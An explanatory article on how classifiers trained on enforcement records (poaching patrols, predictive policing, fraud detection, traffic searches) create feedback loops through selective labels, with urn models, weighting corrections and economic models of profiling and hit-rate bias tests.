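# Feedback loops in classifiers trained on enforcement data

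## How enforcement records become training labels

Agencies and companies that enforce rules can rarely examine every case, so many use a classifier, a statistical model that scores each case by how likely it is to involve an offence. Tax offices score returns, insurers score claims and banks score card payments. The classifier learns from past examples with known outcomes. Most of these examples come from enforcement data, the records produced by enforcement, such as arrests, audit results, account bans and blocked requests. Past decisions about where to look therefore affect what the classifier learns, and its scores then influence where people look next.

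Records from anti-poaching patrols can become training labels for the model that helps plan later patrols. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system called PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) chooses where rangers look for snares in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, which covers about 5,000 square kilometres. PAWS divides the park into cells of one square kilometre and time into three-month periods. A model estimates the risk of poaching in each cell from features such as slope, distance to the nearest river or village, animal density and the distance rangers walked there in the previous period. A planning program then turns these estimates into patrol routes. Rangers walk the routes, remove the snares they find and log each find by GPS. A cell gets the label 1 if they logged any sign of poaching there during the period, and 0 otherwise.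 Retraining the model on the longer record starts the cycle again.

This has already happened in at least one reserve. In *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018), Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues assembled such a record for Huang Ni He in north-eastern China. Part of it came from 34 patrols that an early version of their model had helped direct.

A search here means any act that examines a case closely enough to label it. Examples include a patrol through a cell, a bag search, a tax audit, a human review of an account and a customs inspection. In the set-up of *GraphFC* (2023), customs officers rank import declarations by predicted fraud and by the revenue that an inspection would raise, then inspect the highest-ranked ones.

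### Selective labels

Labels are called selective when they exist only for the cases that an earlier decision led someone to examine. Machine-learning researchers trace the problem to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court finds out whether a defendant would have turned up for trial only if the defendant is released beforehand. Medical statisticians had met the same problem decades earlier, and they call it verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, estimates of how well a diagnosis works can be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on this bias from 1983.

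Cases that nobody searched are commonly stored as negatives. In an average year, the Huang Ni He data held about 30 cells with a find, 9,300 cells that rangers patrolled without finding anything, and 44,500 cells that nobody patrolled. Gurumurthy and colleagues added a random sample of the unpatrolled cells to the negatives, reasoning that experts had avoided those cells because the threat there was low. That may well be true of most of them, but labeling them negative treats the experts' beliefs as observations. A model trained on these labels will tend to direct patrols to areas that were already patrolled.

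In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) express the practice for hospital data as recorded label = true label × tested, where "tested" is 1 for patients who were tested and 0 for those who weren't. A sick patient who was never tested is recorded as healthy. If doctors test one group less often than another with the same symptoms, a model trained on the recorded labels will underestimate illness in the less-tested group, and may then recommend fewer tests for it.

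Training only on the tested patients avoids this in principle. Chang and Wiens assume, roughly, that a test always reveals the truth and that doctors use no relevant information that the model lacks. Under those assumptions, the illness rate among tested patients with given features equals the true rate for those features. But some kinds of patient are hardly ever tested, so the data contain little or no information about them. In enforcement, the missing cases are the ones the classifier scored low. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. The insurer's model could fail to converge on the true pattern of fraud however many claims it processed. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of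 fraud, the model appeared to converge. They base this on simulations and conjecture, without a full proof.

PAWS takes a middle course by training several models, each of which keeps every positive but ignores negatives from cells where patrol effort fell below some threshold. Finding a snare proves that poaching occurred, while a patrol that finds nothing is only weak evidence that it didn't.

In a study of software that tells police where to patrol, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which enforcers find by looking, from reported incidents, which victims or witnesses bring to them. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the classifier sends people. Animals cannot report poaching, so poaching records consist almost entirely of discovered incidents. Card fraud produces both kinds, because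 investigators check a limited number of alerts and the bank learns about the remaining frauds only if customers report them. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) adds that some customers rarely check their statements, so a payment without a complaint cannot reliably be labelled legitimate.

### Four factors behind every count

For discovered incidents, the size of the record follows from four quantities:

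recorded offences in a group = people × search rate × offence rate × detection probability

The search rate is the share of the group that enforcers search. The offence rate is the share of the group that is breaking the rule, whether or not anyone finds out. The detection probability is the chance that a search of an offender finds the offence. The hit rate is the share of searches that find an offence, and it equals the offence rate multiplied by the detection probability.

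The identity holds on average when offenders and non-offenders within a group are equally likely to be searched. Enforcers usually hope to search offenders at a higher rate. If they succeed, either the formula has to use the offence rate among the people they searched, or the group has to be split into smaller ones until the assumption is reasonable.

Detection probability can be far below 1. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that rangers remove 10% of snares. Detection probability also depends on effort. In the data behind PAWS, the share of cells with a find rose with the distance rangers walked in them.

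Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have the same offence rate, 5%, and the same detection probability, 80%, but enforcers search 2% of group A and 8% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 500 | 500 |
| Searches | 200 | 800 |
| Offenders among those searched | 10 | 40 |
| Recorded offences | 8 | 32 |
| Hit rate | 4% | 4% |
| Recorded offences per person | 0.08% | 0.32% |

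The records differ by four to one, the same ratio as the search rates, although the groups behave identically. If unsearched people are labeled as negatives, the model learns from the bottom row and rates group B four times as risky. A model trained only on the searches learns a rate of 4% for both groups, so its comparison between them is correct as long as detection probability is equal.

### How deployment changes the record

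Deploying a classifier directly changes the search rate, as intended. The other changes come from adaptation, which is any change in people's behaviour that enforcement causes. Adaptation takes four forms, each of which affects the record in a different place.

Deterrence means that people offend less because the risk of getting caught has risen. It is hard to measure from patrol data because rangers who patrol less also find less poaching. An earlier study took a drop in finds as a sign that patrols had scared poachers off, but the drop was in places where rangers had cut back after a heavy month. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted a model to Ugandan records from 2010 to 2016 in which the chance of a find depends on how attractive the cell is to poachers, on current patrol effort and on past patrol effort. Past effort had a negative coefficient in every version of the model, between −0.04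 and −0.31, against 0.68 to 2.16 for current effort (both per standard deviation of effort). This suggests that deterrence exists but is small compared with the effect of current patrol effort on finds. The paper covers two parks, but all three rows of results for Murchison Falls match three of the rows for Queen Elizabeth National Park to within 0.004 on every coefficient. Such close agreement is odd for separate places, so it seems safer to count this as evidence from one park.

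Evasion means continuing to offend while changing the information the classifier receives. It lowers the detection probability in the identity, as when a poacher hides a snare better. A disguise that lowers the classifier's score also keeps the offender from being searched at all. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make the corresponding distinction for college admissions, where an applicant can respond to the entry rules by becoming better prepared or by drilling for the test while staying as unprepared as before. Deterrence and evasion both reduce the number of finds, so an enforcer cannot tell from that number which of them occurred.

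Displacement means continuing to offend in a place or on a service that enforcers watch less. Suppose that 100 of the 500 offenders in group B move to group A and search rates stay the same. Expected finds fall from 32 to 25.6 in B and rise from 8 to 9.6 in A. The total drops by 12% even though the number of offenders hasn't changed. In the Ugandan data, past finds in neighbouring cells were associated with more poaching in a given cell, which Xu and colleagues interpret as poachers moving between neighbouring cells. They may be right, but a wave of poaching across a whole district would produce the same pattern.

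Non-reporting, where victims and witnesses stop coming forward because of enforcement, removes reported incidents without changing the four factors. Whitcher, in an essay on predictive policing for the American Mathematical Society, asks who is willing to call the police and who is afraid to, but does not measure either group. The effect on a classifier could go either way. If residents of a heavily searched neighbourhood stop calling the police, its incident count falls, which lowers its score. But the remaining incidents are mostly ones that police discovered, and those depend on where the classifier sent patrols.

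### Loops that reinforce and loops that correct

In a self-reinforcing loop, acting on a prediction produces records that strengthen the same prediction. In the table, the enforcer records 32 offences in group B and 8 in group A. If the enforcer responds by moving 150 of the 1,000 searches from group A to group B, group A gets 50 searches and yields 2 finds, while group B gets 950 and yields 38. The ratio of group B's records to group A's rises from 4 to 19, although neither group's behaviour has changed.

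In a self-correcting loop, acting on a prediction produces records that weaken it. Deterrence can do this if more searches in group B reduce offending there, which weakens support for the prediction that B is the riskier group. How much deterrence it takes depends on what the model trains on. If it trains on hit rates, any fall in B's offence rate puts B below A. If it trains on counts, B's offence rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% just to return the ratio of records to four, which would leave the classifier as wrong as it was at the start.

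Pagan and colleagues warn against equating reinforcing loops with instability and correcting loops with stability. Limits in the system can halt a reinforcing loop. For example, an enforcer cannot search more people than there are in group B. A correcting loop can also oscillate without settling.

Records also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, another park in the 2019 study by Xu and colleagues, many rivers are impossible to cross in the wet season, which changes where patrols can go regardless of what a model predicts. A change in the data over time is called drift. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call it performative drift when a deployed model causes it and intrinsic drift when something else does. The two can occur together, and standard drift detectors register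 the change without identifying its cause.

Their own method tests for the cause experimentally. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, flips the pattern at intervals, and checks whether cases become more or less common where the assigned prediction matches the one suspected of driving the loop. On artificial data with no performative drift, it raised false alarms up to 20% of the time. An enforcer using it would also have to ignore the classifier for some share of cases, which in fraud detection could mean missing some of the fraud.

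### Label delay

Label delay is the time between an act and its confirmed label. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured it on a working fraud-detection system. About 1% of compromised cards were out of use within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days, and cardholders sometimes report a fraud weeks later. A bank that retrained every night and treated each unconfirmed payment as genuine would mislabel the fraud on roughly 70 of every 100 cards first compromised a day earlier.

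Confirmation is slower in other settings. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the gap between noticing a possible problem and confirming it at six months or longer in some cases, and fraudsters use that time to adapt. A delay this long also makes a self-correcting loop more likely to overshoot, because enforcers keep searching group B for months after its offenders have stopped.

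Delayed labels make an estimate of a classifier's performance out of date but do not bias it if neither the length of the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the label, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). The estimate becomes biased when they do, as in card fraud, where Nguyen and colleagues report that the wait for an investigator varies with the alert's risk level. The newest labels therefore come disproportionately from cases that the current classifier already ranks high. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that trains one classifier on investigators' recent feedback and another on the delayed labels, then takes a weighted combination of their scores.

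## Mathematical models of a classifier that learns only from its own searches

A model that learns only from its own finds can go wrong even if patrols change nobody's behaviour. Ensign and colleagues show this with an urn model, in which someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball from a container and adds more balls according to a rule. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the idea in 1923 as a rough model of contagious disease, where each infection makes the next one more likely. In the policing version, each recorded crime makes another recorded crime in the same district more likely.

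Two districts, A and B, share one police officer. The urn holds one ball for every incident on record, red for A and black for B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The patrol comes across an offence with a fixed probability, which is the district's offence rate in this model.
3. If it does, the officer adds a ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

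The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the next patrol goes to A. Ensign and colleagues want this share to match A's true share of crime. They first assume that the record contains only discovered incidents and that officers find offences at the true rate.

### Equal offence rates

Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. A first find in A raises the chance of patrolling A from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. Each further ball changes the proportions by less, so the share of red balls eventually settles. If the two districts have the same offence rate, it ought to settle at 50%.

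*Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) sets out the theorem that Ensign and colleagues rely on. When the rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value. This value follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

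More starting records make the outcome less random without making it more accurate. In the earlier example, two groups with the same offence rate had 8 and 32 recorded offences because enforcers searched the second group more. If an urn starts with those numbers of balls, the first group's long-run share of patrols averages 20%, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The average equals the starting share because each find adds a red ball with probability equal to the current share of red balls. On average, then, the loop neither widens nor closes the original gap. If the officer had tossed a fair coin each day to choose which group to patrol, each group's share of recorded offences would have converged to 50%.

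Results also vary more when new records carry more weight relative to old ones. If the officer added ten balls per find instead of one, the average would stay at 20%, but the standard deviation would rise to about 18 points. A few early finds could then determine where most patrols go.

### Unequal offence rates

If patrols find an offence 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the correct split is 47.6% of patrols to A and 52.4% to B. But Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, whatever the starting records.

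If A's share of the balls is *x* and the two offence rates are *a* and *b*, the urn gains *ax* red balls and *b*(1 − *x*) black ones on an average day. When *a* is smaller than *b*, the red share of the new balls is smaller than *x*, so *x* tends to fall. This holds at every value of *x* between 0 and 1, so *x* tends to keep falling towards zero.

The theorem describes the urn's limit, which takes a very long time to approach when the rates are this close. An urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour and follows its average path needs about 2.9 million patrols before A's share drops to one third. After 3,650 patrols, or ten years for one officer, A's share has fallen to about 47%, which happens to be close to the correct split, and chance typically moves it about 3 points either way. Over periods that matter to a police force, the starting records and chance can therefore have more influence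 than a small difference in offence rates.

The urn shifts towards one district faster when the districts' rates differ more, and when old records are forgotten. Ensign and colleagues simulated it for two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day and starting records of 609 and 379 incidents. Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate a model that trains only on recent data. Over 1,000 days the runs moved towards sending all patrols to the first district. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without forgetting, but in that case the first district's average share of patrols reaches only about 70% after 1,000 days. Forgetting seems to account for much of the shift over that period, presumably because it removes old records that would otherwise dilute the new ones.

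### Adding reported incidents

Police records usually also contain reported incidents. Let *w* be the weight of discovered incidents in the record and 1 − *w* the weight of reported ones, and assume that people report incidents at the true rates. On an average day the urn gains:

- *wax* + (1 − *w*)*a* balls for A
- *wb*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *w*)*b* balls for B

Only the first term in each line depends on where the officer goes. The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals *x*, because adding balls in that proportion leaves the share unchanged. Rearranging that condition gives a quadratic:

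*w*(*b* − *a*)*x*² + [*w*(*a* − *b*) − (1 − *w*)(*a* + *b*)]*x* + (1 − *w*)*a* = 0

With the Oakland rates and equal weights, *a* = 3.69, *b* = 2.82 and *w* = 0.5, so the equation becomes:

−0.435*x*² − 2.82*x* + 1.845 = 0

Its roots are 0.599 and −7.08. Only the first can be a share, so the first district gets about 60% of patrols. The correct share is 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues' published formula gives the other root because it applies only when the second district has the higher rate.

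Solving the same quadratic for other weights shows how much the answer depends on the mix of records:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols in the first district |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 99% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reported incidents weaken the runaway without removing it, but at equal weights the remaining error is only about 3 percentage points. The error grows with the difference in offence rates. When they replaced the second district with one that had 2.36 incidents a day, the correct share was 61.0%, while the quadratic gives 65.9%. Large errors arise when nearly all records come from searches, as in poaching.

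Reports also remove the influence of the starting records in the long run. According to Renlund's theorem, the starting balls affect the limit only if each draw adds balls of the drawn colour alone and both colours gain the same number. If the offence rates are equal and reports carry any weight, the urn converges to 50%. The limit is therefore random only if the rates are exactly equal and there are no reports, although the starting balls could still affect the urn's composition for a long time if there are very few reports.

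### Correcting for the chance of a search

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents. After each find, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one to the urn only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. A new red ball then enters with probability *x* × *a* × (1 − *x*), and a new black one with probability (1 − *x*) × *b* × *x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls arrive in the ratio *a* to *b* regardless of where the patrols have gone.

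Suppose the officer makes 1,000 patrols, of which 90% go to A, and the offence rates are again 10% and 11%.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Finds | 90 | 11 |
| Finds left after discarding | 9 | 9.9 |
| Finds divided by the chance of a patrol | 100 | 110 |

The raw counts make A look about eight times as risky as B. Keeping 10% of A's finds and 90% of B's, as in the third row, restores the true ratio of 10 to 11.

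In the last row, weighting the finds gives the same ratio. Each find in A counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 finds, and each find in B counts as 1/0.1, or 10. The totals estimate how many offences the officer would have found by making all 1,000 patrols in A, or all 1,000 in B. Survey statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson estimation, after a 1952 paper on samples in which some people are more likely to be included than others. It uses all 101 finds, whereas discarding removes about 82 of them. The method also works for models more complicated than a count. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes dividing the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) on each labelled case by the probability that the case was labelled.

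An enforcer who logs every search can get the same correction from the hit rates (finds divided by searches), here 90/900 and 11/100. The runaway result depends on a model that uses the number of finds but not the number of searches that produced them.

Weighting becomes unreliable as the chance of a search gets small. B's total of 110 comes from only 11 finds and has a standard deviation of about 31, so the officer could not tell from these data which district has more crime. If only 1% of patrols went to B, the officer would make 10 patrols there, with about a 31% chance of finding nothing, and each find would count as 100.

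If the chance of a patrol in B is zero, the correction fails because there are no finds in B to weight, and the estimate is zero divided by zero. Discarding also fails, because the officer keeps A's finds with probability zero and the record stops changing. Software that always picks the highest-scoring district creates this situation. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) makes the general point that decisions often need some randomness when labels are selective.

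Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, address the same difficulty in a model that tracks how many officers went to each district. If a district gets no officers, its estimated crime rate can stay wrong indefinitely. Their method therefore repeats the previous allocation whenever the new one would leave a district without officers. They prove that it converges to the right allocation if daily crime follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events. This assumption makes it possible to estimate how much crime was missed on days when a district had more crimes than officers. They also show that, without an assumption like this, any method guaranteed to nearly equalise offenders' chances of discovery must at some point send very large numbers of officers to each district in turn.

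Weighting can also make the estimates worse if the enforcer uses the wrong probabilities. Suppose the software recommends A for 90% of patrols, but officers use their own judgement and go there on only 80%. They find 80 offences in A and 22 in B. Dividing these counts by the recommended shares, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 89 and 220, so B appears 2.5 times as risky as A when the true ratio is 1.1. Recommendations are therefore a poor substitute for records of where officers went.

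If a record mixes reports with discovered incidents, only the discovered incidents need correcting. Ensign and colleagues also give more weight to reports from the district that the officer did not visit. Combined with the discarding rule as they describe it, this seems to overcorrect slightly. At the Oakland rates and equal weights, the urn would settle at about 55% rather than 56.7%. The corrected urn appears to reach the right share in their simulations, but a gap of 1.5 points would be easy to miss. They also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial patrol-prediction program.

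Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) object in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* that the correction suits systems trained on arrests, and that it is unclear whether it applies to systems that also use the weather, upcoming events or the locations of liquor shops. Two of the paper's five authors work for SoundThinking, which sells patrol software. The objection seems to confuse a model's inputs with its labels. A model that uses the weather still has to learn from recorded incidents, and an enforcer can weight any that patrols discovered. But weighting doesn't correct for inputs that correlate with race, which is the main problem they want to solve.

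### Testing the assumptions

Ensign and colleagues call the urn's outcome a failure because their goal is to send patrols to each district in proportion to its crime. They justify this goal with the special case where there are exactly enough officers to stop all crime, so a proportional allocation covers every district. Most police forces are not in that position, and their best allocation depends on what they are trying to achieve.

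Elzayn and colleagues consider two other goals: maximising finds, and giving offenders in every district the same chance of discovery. If officers search people at random within each district, the first goal requires sending every officer to the district with the highest offence rate, which is also where the urn model ends up. The second requires allocating searches by population, regardless of offence rates. For two districts of equal size with offence rates of 10% and 11%, 1,000 searches produce 110 finds under the first policy and 105 under the second. Allocating searches in proportion to offence rates also produces about 105.

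The runaway therefore produces a few more finds in this example, but offenders in A face no risk of discovery, and A increasingly appears from the record to have almost no crime. The second problem arises because the urn uses one number both to estimate crime and to allocate patrols. A force could send most patrols to B and still estimate crime in A accurately, as long as it occasionally searched there.

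The trade-off changes if officers can pick out offenders perfectly, the opposite extreme from searching at random. Elzayn and colleagues simulated this using Philadelphia crime reports, with about 564 crimes a day. With 400 officers, keeping the chance of discovery within 4 percentage points across districts did not reduce the number of finds. They treated the reports as a complete record of crime, so the result depends on reporting being equally good everywhere.

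The correction also relies on finds matching true offence rates, because weighting removes the effect of unequal search rates but not of unequal detection probabilities. If both districts have an offence rate of 10%, but a patrol detects 80% of the offences it could find in A and 40% in B, the weighted record will show twice as much crime in A, however much data is collected.

A shortage of officers can also hide differences in crime between districts. If both districts always have more crime than officers can handle, and every patrol records exactly one offence, the number of finds depends only on the number of patrols. Sending 900 patrols to A and 100 to B gives 900 finds in A and 100 in B. After weighting, both districts score 1,000, even if A has three times as much crime.

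Reported incidents help only if patrols do not affect reporting. Suppose heavier policing leads residents of the first Oakland district to report 20% fewer incidents, while the true rates stay at 3.69 and 2.82. With equal weights on discovered and reported incidents, the first district's share in the uncorrected urn settles at 54.9%. Inverse-probability weighting of the discovered incidents lowers it to 54.1%, further from the correct 56.7%, because it removes the feedback that had partly offset the under-reporting. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might not work once discovered and reported incidents stop tracking true crime rates.

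Finally, the urn model keeps offence rates fixed however often the officer visits, so it leaves out the self-correcting effect that deterrence can have.

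## Economic models in which people respond to being targeted

When people respond to the risk of getting caught, targeting changes how much crime occurs as well as which crimes are recorded. In his 2007 book *Against Prediction*, the law professor Bernard Harcourt used this point to argue against profiling, the practice of searching some groups more than others because statistics suggest that they offend more. He condenses the case into two arguments in *Minority Report* (2011).

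One argument about profiling assumes that people offend less when their risk of punishment rises. Enforcers with a fixed number of searches can search one group more only by searching everyone else less. If the profiled group responds weakly and everyone else responds strongly, total crime goes up. Another argument assumes that people don't respond at all. Profiling then pushes the profiled group's share of recorded offenders above its share of actual offenders, and the gap grows each year as enforcers act on the latest statistics. Harcourt calls this the ratchet effect.

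### How accurate targeting can raise crime

In a hypothetical town, 5% of the 800 people in the majority offend, as do 8% of the 200 people in the minority. Enforcers can make 100 searches, and every search of an offender succeeds. At first they search 10% of each group. Then, because the minority offends at a higher rate, they make 50 searches in each group.

Suppose each extra percentage point of search rate lowers the majority's offence rate by 0.4 points and the minority's by 0.1, and each point removed raises the offence rate by the same amount. The majority's search rate falls by 3.75 points, so its offence rate rises by 1.5 points. The minority's search rate rises by 15 points, so its offence rate falls by 1.5 points.

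| | Equal search rates | 50 searches each |
|---|---|---|
| Search rate, majority / minority | 10% / 10% | 6.25% / 25% |
| Offence rate, majority / minority | 5% / 8% | 6.5% / 6.5% |
| Offenders, majority / minority | 40 / 16 | 52 / 13 |
| Total offenders | 56 | 65 |
| Expected finds | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Minority's share of offenders | 29% | 20% |
| Minority's share of finds | 29% | 50% |

Finds and offenders both rise by 16%. A police chief who looked only at finds would call the change a success.

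Each search moved from the majority to the minority adds 0.4 offenders in the majority and removes 0.1 in the minority. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a favourable review of Harcourt's book, Shalizi writes that two things matter, the relative size of the groups and how they respond. But size cancels out when the number of searches is fixed, because removing one search from a larger group changes each member's risk by less but affects proportionally more people.

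Economists usually measure the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in offending for each 1% change in the search rate. Moskos, in a review of *Against Prediction* for the *American Journal of Sociology*, quotes Harcourt as writing that profiling a group with lower elasticity will probably increase crime. The true condition is stricter, because the same percentage fall in offending removes more offenders per head from a group with a higher offence rate. In the example, the offence rates are 5% for the majority and 8% for the minority. If both groups start with equal search rates, moving searches to the minority raises crime only if its elasticity is less than five eighths of the majority's. The example's elasticities, 0.8 for the majority and 0.125 for the minority, easily meet this condition. If the minority's were 0.7, each search moved would deter 0.56 offenders in the minority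 and add 0.4 in the majority, so crime would fall even though the minority is less elastic.

Nobody in this debate has measured the elasticities of the groups concerned. Harcourt admits this, and guesses that whatever leads a group to offend more, such as poor job prospects, probably also makes it less sensitive to punishment. There is some indirect evidence against this guess. In 2002, the economist Nicola Persico compared the distributions of legal earnings in two groups, using earnings as a proxy for what people give up by turning to crime. Dominitz and Knowles write in *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (2005) that his results suggest the higher-crime group is more responsive. Earnings are a rough proxy, so this evidence is far from conclusive, but it means Harcourt's guess can't serve as a default.

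Moskos doubts that offenders respond to enforcement in the way Harcourt's first argument assumes. He thinks many street criminals don't weigh small changes in risk, and that a drug supplier who loses couriers to profiling sends more of them. He also doesn't expect white couriers to step in when police search white drivers less, because the drug trade is racially segregated and most suppliers cannot recruit across racial groups. If he is right, the majority's offending barely rises when police search its members less, and Harcourt's first argument is much weaker. The ratchet effect would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on offenders changing their behavior.

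### The ratchet effect

In the example, 50 searches of each group produce an expected 3.25 finds in each. A model retrained on these counts, with unsearched people stored as negatives, learns a rate of 0.4% for the majority and 1.6% for the minority. It rates the minority as four times as risky as the majority, up from 1.6 times under equal search rates, even though the two groups are now equally risky.

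A model retrained on hit rates estimates 6.5% for both groups, which is correct. But the figures match only because the groups are searched at such different rates. If enforcers respond by going back to searching 10% of each group, the offence rates return to 5% and 8%, the model's output again favours searching the minority, and the policy can swing back and forth. Neither model estimates how many people a search deters, so neither can show that the change added nine offenders.

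Harcourt's ratchet requires several rounds of searches. Suppose enforcers start with equal search rates, then divide each year's 100 searches in proportion to the previous year's finds. The table compares a town where nobody responds to being targeted with the town in the example.

| Year | Minority's share of finds, no response | Minority's share of finds, with response | Minority's share of offenders, with response |
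|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 39% | 36% | 26% |
| 3 | 51% | 41% | 24% |
| 5 | 72% | 47% | 21% |
| 10 | 96% | 50% | 20% |

If searches don't deter offending, the minority's share of offenders stays at 29% while its share of finds approaches 100%, as in the urn model. If they do, the loop stops when the minority gets half of the searches. The two groups' hit rates are then equal, so each group's share of finds matches its share of searches and the allocation no longer changes. At that point, the record overstates the minority's share of offending by a factor of 2.5.

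Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, argues that the ratchet depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that profiling deters nobody, and the second is that police make the obvious mistake of shifting searches toward the higher-offending group gradually, year by year. If nobody responds to profiling and police want as many finds as possible, they should search only that group from the start. In the example, this would produce 8 finds in the first year instead of 5.6.

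This point is right about rational police, but it does little to make the record more reliable. Without the mistake, police would send all the searches to the minority at once, which would immediately raise its share of finds to 100% and make the distortion worse. The mistake is also realistic for software, because a model that learns from counts will make it every time someone retrains it. The table also shows that the distortion remains even with deterrence. Only the unlimited escalation requires Margalioth's first assumption, which Harcourt states openly.

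Margalioth also argues that profiling is always efficient if enforcers implement it properly. Enforcers who know how each group responds can always choose to search everyone equally, so having the option to treat groups differently cannot leave them worse off. In the example, though, the best policy is to send all 100 searches to the majority. The majority's search rate rises to 12.5% and its offence rate falls to 4%, while the unsearched minority's offence rate rises to 9%. If the responses stay linear over that range, this leaves 50 offenders, the fewest for any split. Proper implementation here therefore means targeting the group that offends less. A classifier trained on enforcement data predicts who offends but provides no information about who would stop if searched more.

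Harcourt shows that accurate targeting can increase crime, but not that it will "in all likelihood" do so. His ratchet argument is stronger, at least when applied to records that enforcers read as counts. A prison population reflects the offending population only if offenders in every group face the same risk of imprisonment. But he overstates the problem when he says that only random policing could give an accurate picture, because hit rates correct for unequal searches. He adds that a prison record damages people's jobs, schooling and families, which leads to more crime. That effect would work against deterrence in the profiled group, but the two-group model omits it and Harcourt doesn't estimate its size.

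### What hit rates reveal about bias

Courts and researchers often want to know whether police search a group more because of prejudice or because its members offend more. Comparing search rates doesn't answer this, because it requires knowing who was on the road and available to search, and it cannot separate race from everything else officers noticed. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001), the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd proposed comparing hit rates instead.

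Knowles and colleagues' test for police prejudice assumes that people respond to the risk of being searched. Suppose unprejudiced police want to make as many finds as possible. If searches of one group succeed more often, officers will search that group more and the other group less. Members of the first group will then carry drugs less often, and members of the other group will carry them more often, until the hit rates are equal. If police search a group heavily and its hit rate is still lower, that is a sign of prejudice, because officers could find more by searching someone else. The test needs no information about who was on the road. Knowles and colleagues applied it to Maryland traffic searches and found the gap in search rates between Black and white drivers consistent with no prejudice. Persico and Todd (2004), in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*,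 extended the model to drivers who change some of their characteristics to avoid searches, and reached a similar conclusion about police in Wichita, Kansas.

Elsewhere the hit rates differ. Dominitz and Knowles collected these figures:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| Florida | 25% | 21% | 12% |
| Minneapolis | 13% | 11% | 5% |
| Pennsylvania | 29% | 21% | 17% |

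Under the test, these gaps indicate prejudice against Black and Hispanic motorists if unprejudiced police would have maximised finds. Dominitz and Knowles see little evidence on whether police maximise finds. Police forces often measure performance by arrests, but most people would say that police should reduce crime, and that aim can lead to very different searches. Persico showed in 2002 that the policy with the most finds can even have the most crime.

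In the two-group example, giving each group 50 searches produces the most finds of any split and passes the test, with hit rates of 6.5% each. Searching 10% of everyone leads to less crime but fails the test, because the hit rates of 5% and 8% suggest that police are prejudiced against the majority.

Dominitz and Knowles trace the difference to two features of a group. In their model, each motorist has a personal threshold and offends if the search rate is below it. The hit rate is the share of the group whose thresholds are above the current search rate. The deterrent effect of searching slightly more depends on how many thresholds are just above that rate, because only those motorists would stop offending. A group can have many committed offenders but few people close to stopping. Police who maximise finds equalise hit rates, while police who minimise crime equalise the number of people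 whom one more search would deter. That number cannot be inferred from hit rates, so in general the test fails for police who minimise crime.

They also prove that a lower hit rate in the more heavily searched group still indicates prejudice under three conditions: that group is the more crime-prone one, its thresholds are at least as spread out as the other group's, and higher thresholds are rarer than lower ones over the relevant range. The same conditions are enough if police want to minimise the number of unpunished offences. The spread matters because a group with more tightly bunched thresholds responds more to searches, so unprejudiced police might search it so heavily that its hit rate falls below the other group's.

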